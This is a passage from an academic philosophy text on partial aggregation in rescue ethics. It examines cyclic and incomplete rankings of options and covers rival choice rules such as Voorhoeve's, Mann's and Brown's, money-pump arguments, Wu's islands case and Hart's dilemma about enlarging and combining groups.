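Nebel argues that cycles in "better than" have a consequence even harder to accept than intransitivity. He relies on the principles that anything better than something good is good, and that anything worse than something bad is bad.

He then combines pleasure and pain in a series of 26 lives. The first contains about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. In each later life, the pleasure lasts half as long as in the one before but is slightly more intense, and the pain lasts twice as long but is slightly less intense. The last contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

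Someone who shares Rachels's judgments should think that each life is worse than the one before it, because the large change in duration matters more than the small change in intensity. She should also think that the last life is better than the first, because three years of ecstasy are better than any amount of mild pleasure and a year of agony is worse than any amount of mild pain. For the same reasons, she should call the first life bad and the last one good. So some life in the series is the first good one. It is worse than the life before it, which is not good, and this contradicts the principle about goodness.

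A defender of cycles could reject the principles. Temkin argues similarly that if we repeatedly add hair to a head while slightly enlarging a bald spot, each head may be hairier than the last, although the final one is bald. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because whatever makes a head hairier should also count towards its being hairy. He adds that if we ought to want one outcome and ought to prefer a second to it, it is hard to see how we could have no reason to want the second.

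The defender could instead deny that anything is good or bad except relative to some standard. Nebel replies that the problem returns once we fix the standard. Suppose we are deciding whether to create a person who would have one of these lives. Relative to creating no one, some of the lives still seem good and others bad, and each still seems worse than the one before. He admits he has no decisive proof of his principles, but they are at least as plausible as the judgments that produce the cycle.

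He also uses the series against parity. He thinks that if two things are comparable and only one is good, the good one must be better, and that a bad thing must be worse than a comparable thing that is not bad. If the first life is bad and each later life is either worse than the one before it or on a par with it, then every life in the series must be bad, including the last, so calling some neighbouring lives "on a par" does not help.

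A defender of gaps can reply that anyone who accepts gaps around the neutral level already has a reason to reject Nebel's stronger principles. Suppose "good" means better than some neutral benchmark, and some life is on a par with that benchmark. The life is then not good, but a slightly improved benchmark is. If the gap is insensitive to sweetening, the improved benchmark is still not better than the life. The defender can still accept that anything better than something good is good, which is all Nebel needs to argue against cycles.

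His argument has less force against cycles in what a rescuer ought to choose. All three rescues in the three-group case are good, so their cycle does not conflict with the principle about goodness. A similar problem arises if the medicine will go to the people with headaches unless the rescuer redirects it. Redirecting it to the dying person would be an improvement. Redirecting it to the injured would be more choiceworthy still, but it would not be an improvement, because the headaches outweigh the injuries. A defender of the cycle can answer that "an improvement" here just means an option that beats leaving things alone, so the example only repeats the three verdicts she already accepts.

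### Reasons that hold only between two options

Mann defends this sort of cycle by arguing that a claim supports an option only against a particular alternative, never overall. Curing headaches, for example, may be a reason to choose C rather than B but not a reason to choose C rather than A. On the opposing view, which she calls global relevance, a claim counts in an option's favour against every available alternative or does not count at all.

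She argues that even the strength of a claim depends on what we compare. One of her cases involves a person we can call Xena and a million others. The numbers give each person's well-being, from 0 (death) to 100 (full health).

| Option | Xena | Each of the million |
|---|---|---|
| Save everyone but leave the headaches | 100 | 99 |
| Cure the million and let Xena die | 0 | 100 |
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 |

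The choice between the top two options is the familiar choice between a life and a million headaches, so the rescuer should save Xena. But on a global view, people's claims must hold for the whole menu. Suppose we measure each person's claim from the worst that could happen to her. Curing the million satisfies a million claims of strength 100, for a total of 100,000,000. Saving everyone satisfies Xena's claim of 100 and a million claims of 99, for a total of 99,000,100. All of these claims are strong enough to be relevant, so on this view the rescuer should let Xena die.

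One could first rule out helping nobody, since it is worse for everyone than leaving the headaches. Mann blocks this by adding a person who gets a headache under the top two options but not if nobody is helped. Helping nobody is then better for that person, so it remains an option, and Xena still dies under the view.

Other starting points for measuring claims have different problems. Measuring from the next level down gives the right answer in the table above, where a person in full health has two satisfied claims, one to be alive and one to be free of a headache. But it fails if the rescuer could also leave Xena at any level from 1 to 100. Her claim to life then divides into 100 claims of strength 1, none stronger than a claim against a headache, so a million headaches outweigh them.

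If we instead measure how far each person falls short of her best possible outcome, we can end up treating a small difference between two options as if it were a large one. In Mann's example, one option leaves one person at 9.99999 and a million others at 100. Another raises that person to 10 and lowers each of the million to 90. A third would put the one person at 100 but kill the million. Because the third option is available, the one person's shortfall is about 90 under either of the first two. If a shortfall of 10 is too small to be relevant to one of 90, the view favors the second option over the first, which gives her an extra 0.00001 but takes ten points from each of a million people.

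Mann concludes that no global definition of a claim will work, though her three examples do not prove this. Voorhoeve restricts ARC to cases in which each person has only two possible levels of well-being. The pairwise account needs no such restriction. When we compare just two options, nobody has more than two levels, so the strength of each claim is clear.

On Mann's view, every pair of options has a definite result, so there are no gaps. This completeness comes from ARC's assumption that claims have exact strengths, not from the pairwise nature of reasons. Someone could agree that reasons hold only between two options and still think that some comparisons are too imprecise to have a winner. The account therefore supports cycles over gaps only if we already accept exact strengths.

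### What any rule for three options must give up

*Contraction consistency*, also known as Sen's condition Alpha, poses a difficulty for a rule for choosing from all three groups. It requires an option that is permissible in a set to stay permissible when other options are removed. For example, if it is permissible to choose fish from a menu, it should still be permissible when the kitchen runs out of soup.

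No option in the cycle can meet this condition, because B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. If an option is permissible when all three groups need help, it becomes impermissible when the only alternative left is the one that beats it. Anyone who keeps all three verdicts must therefore either permit none of the three options or violate contraction consistency.

### Voorhoeve's rule and the redescription of options

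Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by looking at the whole menu. When the rescuer could save someone from death, headaches are irrelevant, whichever option she is considering. In the three-group case, A has relevant claims worth 100, B has 1,000 and C has none, so she should choose B. If the dying person were not there, headaches would become relevant and she should choose C.

Voorhoeve defends the change by appealing to his limit on how far aggregation may depart from one-to-one comparisons. Curing headaches departs too far from them when the rescuer could save a life instead, but not when the most she could otherwise do for anyone is prevent a serious injury.

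He answers the charge of inconsistency by describing the options more finely. Curing headaches when they are relevant is a different option from curing them when they are not. The ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. cure the headaches when they are relevant
2. prevent the serious injuries
3. save the life
4. cure the headaches when they are irrelevant

This ranking is transitive. Contraction consistency also holds, because removing A replaces the fourth option with the first, so the smaller menu is not really a subset of the larger one.

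Temkin says that on this approach transitivity "fails to apply" to the options we started with, and that we lose the ability to compare fixed alternatives two at a time. Voorhoeve replies that transitivity does apply to the redescribed options. The two versions of curing the headaches can never appear on the same menu, but we can still judge one better than the other. He grants that the method is less convenient, since the rescuer must see the whole menu before she knows which claims are relevant. After that, she can compare the options in pairs. If the first nine groups in a long series are relevant to a death and the rest are not, she can work up to the ninth group and stop.

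If any change in the menu created a new option, no pattern of choice could violate the condition, and redescription would be too easy a defence. Voorhoeve avoids this by allowing only distinctions that the moral view treats as grounds for choice. Relevance is such a ground on his view, so his answer succeeds against the charge of inconsistency, though it leaves open whether relevance should depend on the whole menu.

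Mann accepts the answer but thinks the rule gives the wrong verdict in other cases. Suppose the rescuer has these options:

- save one person from death
- save 1,000 people from serious injury
- save 999 people from serious injury and a million from headaches

With her strengths of 100, 10 and 0.1, the mixed group beats each of the other two in pairwise choices. Against the death, the headaches do not count, but the 999 injuries are worth 9,990 against 100. Against the 1,000 injuries, the headaches do count, and the mixed group wins by 109,990 to 10,000. But when all three groups are available, Voorhoeve's rule excludes the headaches from every comparison because one of the options is to prevent a death. Under this rule, the rescuer should prevent the 1,000 injuries, which are worth 10,000 against the mixed group's 9,990. She should therefore prevent one extra injury instead of a million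 headaches, because of a dying person she will not save in either case.

Voorhoeve could say that respect for the dying person requires the rescuer to ignore the headaches completely. Mann thinks it is equally plausible that respect only requires the rescuer not to count them against the dying person's claim. Mann's reading seems better, since ignoring the headaches does nothing for that person. A more generous threshold would not solve the problem, because the headaches should count against the injuries but not against the death, and no rule that decides once for the whole set of options which claims are relevant can allow that.

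Privitera objects that Voorhoeve's theory requires a cyclic pattern of choice, which creates two problems that he does not solve. She notes that redescription guarantees a best option on every feasible menu, since no feasible menu contains both versions of the same rescue. But she also warns that someone who follows the theory could be exploited over a series of choices. She adds that if morality requires people to do the right thing even when it involves a moderate sacrifice, ARC will sometimes require them to make unnecessary sacrifices. Redescription may justify each choice in the series, but the agent still bears the losses.

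### Rules that use only the pairwise verdicts

If reasons hold only between two options, the natural rule is to choose a maximal option (plain maximisation). In Mann's case, this rule correctly selects the mixed group, which beats both alternatives. In the three-group case, no option is maximal, so the rule permits nothing. A defender could accept this as a dilemma in which the rescuer does wrong whatever she does. But that leaves her with no guidance, and it implies that saving 100 people from serious injury is wrong in the same way as curing headaches while someone dies.

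Brown proposes a rule that always permits at least one option. He takes the relation "at least as choiceworthy as" and adds every comparison that transitivity requires, which gives its *transitive closure*. In the three-group case, A is at least as choiceworthy as C, and C is at least as choiceworthy as B, so the closure makes A at least as choiceworthy as B. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so all three options are equally choiceworthy under the closure, and all three are permissible.

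Brown describes the options in such a cycle as morally on a par, because each beats one alternative and loses to another. Each pair here has a strict winner, so this is not parity in Chang's sense. Brown also supports the rule with a condition he calls Expansion Consistency, which says that if an option is permissible, any option at least as choiceworthy in a direct comparison with it is permissible too. Under this condition, permitting one member of a cycle means permitting them all.

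Mann objects that Brown's rule permits the rescuer to cure headaches when she could save a life, which seems just as wrong here as it does with only two groups. The rule also permits some options that beat nothing. With Mann's numbers, an added option of saving ten people from serious injury would tie with saving the life (A), at 100 each, and lose to both B and C. The rule would still permit it, because it ties with A and the closure puts A level with everything. The rescuer would then be permitted to save ten people from serious injury when she could save 100 people from the same injury.

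The difficulty with the headaches extends to every rule that depends only on which option wins each pair and treats the options evenly. Each group in the three-group case has one win and one loss, so such a rule has no basis for forbidding C while permitting B. To justify that difference, we need more information about the comparisons.

### Maximin Partial Justification

Mann finds this information in how each option loses. She compares the problem to a boxing championship in which each of three boxers has won one fight and lost one. The judges might hold it against a boxer if she lost by a knockout while the other two lost on points, but they would still be judging fights between two people.

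She measures a loss by the total strength of the claims that still count for the losing option against the option that beats it. She calls this its partial justification.

| Option | Loses to | Claims that still count in its favour | Partial justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | One claim against death | 100 |
| B | C | 100 claims against serious injury | 1,000 |
| C | A | None | 0 |

If the rescuer chooses B, someone may ask why she did not cure the headaches, and she can point to the 100 serious injuries. If she chooses C, she cannot justify her choice to the dying person, because the headaches have no weight against a death. B has the greatest partial justification, so she should choose B.

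The full rule, Maximin Partial Justification, has five steps:

1. Choose an option that no alternative beats, if there is one.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest groups of options such that nothing outside the group beats anything inside it. Set aside every option that belongs to no such group.
3. For each remaining option, find the remaining options that beat it, and work out its partial justification against each.
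4. Take the lowest of these figures as the option's score.
5. Choose the option with the highest score.

To see why the second and fourth steps matter, suppose the rescuer can save one person from death, 100 or 200 people from serious injury, one or two million people from headaches, or one person from a headache. The single headache loses to every other option, so the second step removes it. Curing one million headaches loses to curing two million and to saving the life. It has a partial justification of 100,000 against curing two million but none against saving the life, and the fourth step takes the lowest figure, so its score is zero. Curing two million also scores zero. Saving the life scores 100, and preventing 100 or 200 injuries scores 1,000 or 2,000, so the rescuer should prevent the 200 injuries. If the fourth step took the highest figure instead, she would have to cure one million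 headaches even though she could cure two million.

Mann rejects measuring a defeat by its margin, as in basketball, though this may seem more natural, because a rule that favours the narrowest defeat would then choose the headaches. B beats A by 900, C beats B by 99,000, and A beats C by only 100, so the narrowest defeat belongs to C, the headaches.

A rule based on ratios would avoid that result. A has a tenth of the weight that defeats it, B has a hundredth, and C has none. The rule would forbid curing the headaches but require the rescuer to save the life instead of preventing the injuries. Its drawback is that the choice between A and B depends on how many headaches there are. With 20,000 headaches instead of a million, B has half the weight that defeats it, so the rule switches to B. Mann's rule chooses B however many headaches there are. That is a point in its favour, but her explanation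 of why C is the worst choice does not by itself show that B is better than A.

Mann considers the objection that her rule brings back global reasons, since it gives each option a single score and chooses the option with the highest. She replies that each score comes from a contest between two options, whereas global relevance would be like putting all the boxers in the ring together. This explains why the rule avoids the problem with the mixed group. But the rule still requires comparing how much the rescuer can say for B against C with how much she can say for A against B, so a defender of pairwise reasons has to allow comparisons between different contests.

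### Comparing the rules

These four rules all keep the cycle. The table compares them with the rule of choosing any maximal option from the cut-off model's incomplete ranking. That ranking places A above C and leaves B unranked against both.

| Rule | A or B | B or C | A or C | All three available | Contraction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-menu relevance | B | C | A | B | Violates it |
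| Plain maximisation | B | C | A | Nothing | Satisfies it |
| Transitive closure | B | C | A | A, B or C | Violates it |
| Maximin Partial Justification | B | C | A | B | Violates it |
| Incomplete ranking, any maximal option | A or B | B or C | A | A or B | Satisfies it |

Voorhoeve's and Mann's rules both switch from B to C when A drops out. Under Brown's rule, dropping any one option makes another impermissible. Plain maximisation permits nothing from the full menu and permits the winner of whichever pair remains, so dropping an option makes no other option impermissible. With the incomplete ranking, dropping A makes C permissible alongside B. An option that is unbeaten on a large menu remains unbeaten when other options are removed, so neither plain maximisation nor the incomplete ranking can violate contraction consistency.

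The incomplete ranking does violate Beta, a companion condition of Sen's, which requires that if two options are both permissible on a small menu, a larger menu permits either both or neither. B and C are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding A rules out only C. This would be strange if B and C were equally good, but we should expect it if they are unranked relative to each other, because A can then beat C without beating B.

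Redescription works best for Voorhoeve, since on his view the headaches lose their relevance when saving a life is an option. Mann cannot give this answer, because on her account the headaches are relevant to the injuries whether or not anyone is dying, so adding A changes nothing between B and C. She can say instead that A's presence creates a new demand for justification. A rescuer who chooses C must now explain why she did not save the life, and she cannot. This is a sensible reason for the switch, but it amounts to denying that choices of this kind must satisfy contraction consistency. Neither answer is obviously available for Brown's rule. When C is removed, saving the life becomes impermissible, although the claims in A and B and their relevance to each other do not change.

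The incomplete ranking has the advantage of consistency, but it permits the rescuer to save one life instead of preventing 100 serious injuries. A similar problem arises with the mixed group. One of the ranking's two orderings puts the life first, the mixed group second and the 1,000 injuries last, and the other reverses this order. No option beats another on both orderings, so all three are permissible, although the mixed group seemed clearly right. A stricter rule that permits only options that come first on some ordering would even forbid the mixed group.

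The difference between the approaches is smaller in the earlier four-group example of a death, paralyses, lost fingers and headaches. Voorhoeve's and Mann's rules both require the rescuer to save the fingers. The incomplete ranking permits her to save the fingers or prevent the paralyses, and forbids the other two options.

The acyclic ranking that leaves only B and C unranked selects B from the three groups without violating contraction consistency. It is not transitive, but it satisfies a weaker condition that Nebel mentions, due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura. The condition forbids any loop of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference, which is enough to exclude money pumps. This ranking keeps both of the judgments that motivated partial aggregation and gives up only the judgment that C ranks above B, which has the least support in the surveys. Its defender still has to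 explain why B does not rank above C.

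## Cyclic verdicts over a series of choices

So far the rescuer has seen all her options together. If she learns of them one at a time and follows the same pairwise verdicts, she can end up back at the option she started with.

Suppose she is on her way to save the one person from death (A) when she learns that she could turn round and save the 100 people from serious injury (B). B beats A, so she turns round. Next she learns that she could cure the million headaches (C), and C beats B, so she changes course again. Finally she learns that she can still save the first person. That person has by now spent hours in terror, so this option (A−) is slightly worse than A, but it still saves a life, so it beats C.

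The rescuer therefore saves the person she first set out to save, after a series of switches that ARC required and a distressing delay that benefits nobody. Philosophers call such a series a *money pump* because, in the standard version, a trader charges the agent a small fee for each exchange, so she loses money through her own cyclic preferences. In the rescue case, the person waiting suffers from the delay, and she could fairly ask why the rescuer did not just keep going.

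The objection has four premises:

1. B beats A, C beats B, and A− beats C.
2. These verdicts still hold when the choice is one of a series.
3. At each point, the rescuer should choose the better of the two options in front of her.
4. A correct view never requires a series of choices that leaves someone worse off, and nobody better off, than another series the rescuer could have chosen.

Voorhoeve can deny the second premise, because on his view the whole menu determines which claims are relevant. If the menu includes everything the rescuer can still bring about, headaches stay irrelevant as long as she can save the dying person, so she stops at B. But this reply works only if she knows she can go back. If she wrongly believes the dying person can no longer be saved, she switches to the headaches and the pump works as before.

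### Foresight and plans

The usual replies reject the third premise. According to the first, a sensible rescuer reasons backwards from the last choice (backward induction). She knows that if she switches to C, she will later switch to A−. Her second choice is therefore between B and A−, so she would keep B. Her first choice is then between A and B, so she switches to B and stays there.

She avoids this pump if she has foresight, but the result depends on where she starts. Let B− and C− be slightly worse versions of B and C, and suppose that declining an offer ends the series.

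| She starts with | Offers, in order | With foresight she ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, A− | B |
| B | C, A, B− | C |
| C | A, B, C− | A |

In each case she ends with the option that beats her starting point. If she starts out helping the injured, she ends up curing headaches and letting someone die whom she could have saved.

Foresight also fails to protect the rescuer when the choices are arranged differently. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump for agents with foresight in 2020, and we can build one from the three groups. Suppose the rescuer can first accept A−, now a rough rescue that causes the one person some avoidable distress. If she declines, she can accept C. If she declines that too, she chooses between A and B. She knows that she would choose B over A at the end, and that she would therefore accept C at the second choice, because she would choose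 C over B. Declining A− would therefore lead to C, and she chooses A− over C, so she accepts A−. She could have had A by declining twice and then choosing it.

The second reply is that she should make a plan and stick to it. This defeats any pump she can foresee, including the last one. But since every option loses to another, she needs a further rule to choose the plan, such as Mann's, which selects B. She must then refuse to switch to the headaches even when B and C are the only options left. So in a series of choices she avoids the pump by setting aside the verdict that C beats B, which is one of the judgments she wanted to keep.

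Neither reply helps with unexpected offers. She might adopt a rule against accepting a worse version of something she has already given up, but in the first pump this would forbid her to save a life because she could have saved it earlier. A transitive ranking never requires a series like this, even when every offer is a surprise. Each switch it required would give her something better than everything she had before, so she could not end up with a worse version of her starting point.

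### Many small risks

A different argument uses choices that affect different people. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) imagines someone who has swallowed poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. One antidote is certain to save his life but won't cure the headache. Another would do both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. It seems permissible to bring him the second antidote, and then to do the same for each later victim.

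After a billion victims, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. Over a long enough series, it becomes nearly certain that about one victim in every billion will die while the rest lose their headaches. Dougherty concludes that we cannot both permit such risks and forbid curing many headaches when doing so would kill one person, but he takes no view on which to give up. Parfit remarks that we should not ignore a tiny chance when we will take it very many times, which suggests one solution.

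*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) defends full aggregation with an argument from risk. The argument compares three cases, given here as Wu later simplified them, where N is some enormous number.

- You can cure one headache by snapping your fingers, with a one in N chance that someone else dies. Snapping is permissible and perhaps required, just as one may drive to fetch someone an aspirin.
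- You can cure N headaches by snapping your fingers, but one random person among N others will certainly die. Snapping is wrong.
- You walk down a corridor past N buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives another person one of the N tickets in a lottery. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and its holder, if it has one, dies.

Pressing any one button seems just like snapping in the first case. But if you press them all, you cure N headaches and exactly one person dies, as in the second case. The lottery removes the small chance in Dougherty's series that everyone survives.

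### Wu's islands

Wu (2021) shows in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the problem does not depend on risk. He assumes that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, at any scale, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer knows she will choose between two islands on each of three days. Nobody lives on more than one island, and no choice affects the options on another day.

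| Day | She must save | She must leave |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

She saves exactly half as many lives, arms and fingers by following each day's verdict as she could have saved by doing the opposite. In a single choice between the two totals, any plausible version of partial aggregation would require the larger one.

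The three daily verdicts form a cycle, but they involve different people, so the rescuer never reverses an earlier choice. Foresight does not help her, because nothing she does on Monday changes what she can or will do on Tuesday. She reaches the larger total only if she plans for all three days together.

We need three further assumptions, which Wu makes explicit, to derive a contradiction from the islands or the corridor. The first is that what one may or must do in a single choice is the same when that choice is part of a series of independent ones. The second is that if one may or must make each choice in a series, one may or must choose the whole series. The third is that if one may or must choose the whole series, one may or must choose its total outcome in a single choice between total outcomes. Wu distinguishes three versions of these assumptions, which go from permissions to a permission,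 from requirements to a requirement, and from requirements to a permission. Partial aggregation with cyclic verdicts conflicts with all three versions.

He thinks the package combines two incompatible ways of choosing over time. On the Immediate Perspective, the agent judges each choice by its effects, including those on her later options. On the Planning Perspective, she compares the final outcomes of all the available series of choices and carries out one of the best series. In ordinary cases with transitive rankings, the two perspectives lead to the same choices, so people do not notice that they rely on both.

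The Immediate Perspective gives the smaller total. Wu defends it by arguing that Wednesday's islanders give the rescuer no reason to act on Monday, since nothing she does on Monday affects them or her ability to help them. Similarly, being able to make David Attenborough's lunch tastier next Sunday would give her no reason to do anything today. Horton objects that if she could also save either total all at once on Monday, she would have to choose the larger one. It seems absurd to forbid her to produce in one step the result of the choices she must otherwise make.

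The Planning Perspective gives the larger total, but Horton has a different objection to it. If the rescuer has a weak heart and may die after Monday, whom she should save on Monday depends on how long she will live. Wu points out that each objection relies on the perspective that the other attacks, and he concludes that a defender of partial aggregation should keep to one perspective. But both results are hard to believe, and the defender has to accept one of them whichever perspective she chooses.

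### Whether the reply helps cycles or gaps

Wu's other reply is that each version of the package conflicts with something many people accept, quite apart from partial aggregation.

The version for permissions conflicts with parity. Suppose coffee and tea are on a par for someone, and an extra dollar on either side does not change this. On Monday she may choose tea alone over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee alone over tea plus a dollar. She has then had one of each, when she could have had one of each and two dollars. The version for permissions also conflicts with limits on our duties to strangers. One may keep a tiny fraction of a dollar when giving it up would bring one stranger a dollar. It does not follow that one may keep a whole dollar when giving it up would bring a dollar to each of an enormous number of strangers.

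Inferring that a whole series of choices is required because each choice is required conflicts with personal prerogatives, which are permissions to put one's own interests first. Someone should accept an extra second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but need not accept decades of pain to spare any number of people an hour each. Wu describes a series of 20,000 such choices and gives the total as about five and a half decades, but 20,000 seconds is only about five and a half hours. Reaching five and a half decades would take well over a billion choices, and it is less obvious that someone who has already suffered for decades must accept another second.

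For the version from requirements to a permission, Wu uses a case from Warren Quinn. A machine gives a person electric shocks at a level from 0 to 1,000, and she receives $10,000 each time she raises the level by one. She should accept each increase because it makes so little difference to her pain, yet she should prefer no shocks and no money to excruciating shocks and $10 million.

These conflicts help a defender of gaps more than a defender of cycles. Suppose a ranking comes from a set of admissible orderings, each of which values a series by adding up its parts. If the rescuer must make a certain choice every day, every ordering favours that choice every day, so every ordering also favours the whole series of choices. If she is only permitted to make each choice, different orderings may support her on different days, and possibly none supports the whole series.

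| Version of the package | Wu's conflicting case | Cyclic verdicts | Agreement among additive orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions to a permission | Coffee and tea | Must reject it | Must reject it |
| Requirements to a requirement | Decades of pain | Must reject it | Can keep it |
| Requirements to a permission | Electric shocks | Must reject it | Can keep it |

Agreement among orderings provides a principled reason to accept some of the versions and reject others, though Wu doubts that there is one. It also means that the defender of gaps has to reject only the version that conflicts with parity, which anyone who accepts parity already rejects. The defender of cycles has to reject the last version as well, and Wu's example there is a case of cyclic preferences. That example will not persuade someone who doubts that preferences may be cyclic, and Wu accepts that cyclic preferences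 are far more controversial than partial aggregation.

The islands case is still partly a problem for the defender of gaps. Suppose one admissible ordering has its lexical cut-off between lives and arms, and another has it between arms and fingers. Monday's and Tuesday's islands are then unranked, while on Wednesday the rescuer must save the life. She may therefore do exactly what the cyclic verdicts require and end with the smaller total. Money pumps against gaps rely on permissions of this kind. But she can also follow one of the orderings all week without making a forbidden choice. On the first ordering she saves three lives and 1,600 fingers, and on the second she saves one life and 120 arms. A rescuer with cyclic verdicts can reach the larger total only by going against the verdict on at least one day.

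Horton's original button example raises a separate problem for cut-offs, because an ordering that puts preventing deaths first forbids taking even a tiny risk of death to spare someone a headache.

### Enlarging and combining groups

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, also argues that every form of partial aggregation faces a dilemma when the groups contain claims of different strengths. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the dilemma with four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Each harm has half the weight of the next worse one, as in his tie-breaking example. The weaker claim is relevant in every pairing except death and the loss of a finger, which are too far apart.

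The first horn concerns *enlarging* groups. One death outweighs 1,000 lost fingers. If we add 100 lost limbs to the death and five lost limbs to the fingers, some local views first match the death with four of the five limbs. Once the death is matched, the 1,000 fingers outweigh the 100 limbs, so the group with the fingers wins. The group with the death therefore loses after gaining more claims of the same kind than the other group did. The result is even stranger if the 100 added claims are against paraplegia, since that group then gains claims that are both stronger and more numerous.

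Hart agrees with Horton that this is devastating, but thinks a view can avoid it by matching each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. The claims involving limbs then cancel each other, and the claim of the person facing death remains unmatched. Hart defends this rule, Match by Closeness, by asking what we could tell the people we do not save. He argues that it is better to tell someone facing paraplegia that we are saving others from paraplegia than that we are saving fingers.

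In his thesis, Van Gils considers a more permissive rule, under which the rescuer has no duty to save one group rather than the other when two ways of matching claims favour different groups. If both ways of matching the limbs were acceptable here, the additions would turn a duty to save the dying person's group into a mere permission. That is milder than a reversal, but it still weakens the case for saving a group by adding more to that group than to its rival.

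The second horn concerns combining groups. Saving five limbs takes priority over preventing one death, and saving 1,000 fingers takes priority over preventing 100 paraplegias. Yet when the rescuer must choose between saving the limbs and fingers and preventing the death and paraplegias, Match by Closeness requires her to prevent the death and paraplegias. The limbs cancel against some of the paraplegias, so the death remains and the fingers are irrelevant. This violates a principle Hart calls Weak Additivity.

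He shows that every version of partial aggregation with these verdicts leads to a violation, because we can also divide the same people into different pairs. One death beats 1,000 fingers, and 100 paraplegias beat five limbs. Combining these winners gives the death and the paraplegias, which were the losers before. Whichever side the rescuer must save in the combined choice, she goes against the verdicts in one of the two divisions. *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* (Steuwer 2020) also defends limited aggregation, and Hart credits Steuwer with recognising that the second horn is unavoidable.

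Hart replies that Weak Additivity is only a default. A second bookend is worth more to someone who has the first, and a football team can win even if each of its players is worse than the opposing player in the same position. Claims can also interact, because a claim to be saved from death can make a claim to be saved from losing a finger irrelevant. Hart would still keep the principle that the first horn violates. In that horn, one side gains claims that are better in some respect and worse in none, whereas in the second horn, one side gains stronger claims and the other gains more claims.

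Horton supports the point with a case involving two pairs of buttons. One pair offers a choice between preventing the death and saving the limbs, and the other between preventing the paraplegias and saving the fingers. The rescuer can press one button in each pair. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she seems to face two choices and should save the limbs and the fingers. If her arms are slightly longer, she seems to face one choice and may prevent the death and the paraplegias instead.

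Hart answers that the rescuer's arm span makes no difference. She should treat the pairs separately either way, because her choice in one pair does not limit her choice in the other. This resolves the problem about arm span, but it commits Hart to the Immediate Perspective. The rescuer must allow the death and the paraplegias, although she could have prevented them and would have had to do so in an all-or-nothing choice. If someone rewired the buttons so that the death was paired with the fingers and the paraplegias with the limbs, she would have to prevent the death and the paraplegias instead.

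The four verdicts behind the second horn form a cycle. The limbs beat the death, the death beats the fingers, the fingers beat the paraplegias, and the paraplegias beat the limbs. Because of this cycle, Hart cannot avoid the horn, and no transitive ranking can contain all four verdicts.

When groups are ranked by agreement among additive orderings, combining them cannot reverse the ranking. Let P, Q, R and S be groups with no members in common, and suppose P beats Q and R beats S. On every admissible ordering, P's total is higher than Q's and R's is higher than S's, so the total for P and R together is higher than the total for Q and S together. P and R together therefore beat Q and S together.

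The proof still works for orderings with a cut-off. These have one total for harms above the line and another for harms below it, and the second matters only if the first totals are equal. If P or R wins on the first total, the combined group wins on it too, because the other winner at least ties there. If both pairs tie on the first total, P and R both win on the second, so the combined group does too.

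We can apply this to Hart's groups by giving the four harms weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The cut-off is just below death in one ordering and just above the loss of a finger in the other.

| Choice | Hart | Cut-off below death | Cut-off above fingers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 limbs | Limbs | Death | Limbs | Gap |
| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 fingers | Fingers | Fingers | Paraplegias | Gap |
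| 1 death or 1,000 fingers | Death | Death | Death | Death |
| 100 paraplegias or 5 limbs | Paraplegias | Paraplegias | Paraplegias | Paraplegias |
| Death and paraplegias, or limbs and fingers | Death and paraplegias | Death and paraplegias | Death and paraplegias | Death and paraplegias |

The first two verdicts become gaps in the ranking, and the other two combine as Weak Additivity requires. The rescuer may still choose the limbs first and the fingers second, which leaves her with the worse total in the last row, but the ranking never requires her to.

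The proof depends on additivity. Suppose, as in the example based on Broome's argument, that preventing n harms of strength s is worth s × n/(n + 1), and that we add these values across different kinds of harm. Preventing one harm of strength 60 is then worth more than preventing one of 55, and preventing another of 60 is worth more than preventing one of 59. But preventing both harms of strength 60 is worth 40, while preventing the harms of 55 and 59 is worth 57, so the verdict reverses even though the ordering is complete and transitive.

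If the cut-off is below death, no number of paraplegias outweighs a death, which is the same drawback as in the three-group model. Moving the cut-off to just below paraplegia removes that drawback and leaves the combined verdict unchanged. But 100 paraplegias then outweigh any number of lost fingers, which is the opposite of Hart's verdict.

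## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

A transitive ranking with gaps never requires a rescuer to switch her way to a worse option than the one she started with, but it can permit her to. Suppose again that she is on her way to save one person from death (A) when she learns that she could save 100 people from serious injury instead (B). In the cut-off model A and B are unranked, so she may turn round. Suppose she does, and then learns that she can still save the first person. He has spent hours in terror by now, so this option (A−) is worse than A. But if two options remain unranked when one is slightly improved, they usually remain unranked when it is slightly worsened, so A− and B are also unranked, and she may go back. If she does, she ends up with A− when she could have had A by carrying on.

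ARC required every switch in the pump against cycles, but here she could have refused either one. If A and B had been exactly equal, she could not have made both switches, because B would then have ranked above A−.

The loss can be large. In the cut-off model, saving one life is unranked against preventing 11 or more serious injuries. Suppose she starts by choosing to help the 100 injured people, and each time she switches to the dying person and back, one more of them is beyond help. The ranking allows every switch, but after 89 round trips she can help only 11 of them.

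The objection to cyclic verdicts assumed only that a correct view never *requires* a series of choices that leaves someone worse off and nobody better off. A critic of gaps in the ranking needs the stronger premise that a correct view never *permits* such a series. This premise is still reasonable, since someone who waited for hours to no purpose has a complaint whether the rescuer was required to leave him or only permitted to.

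### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

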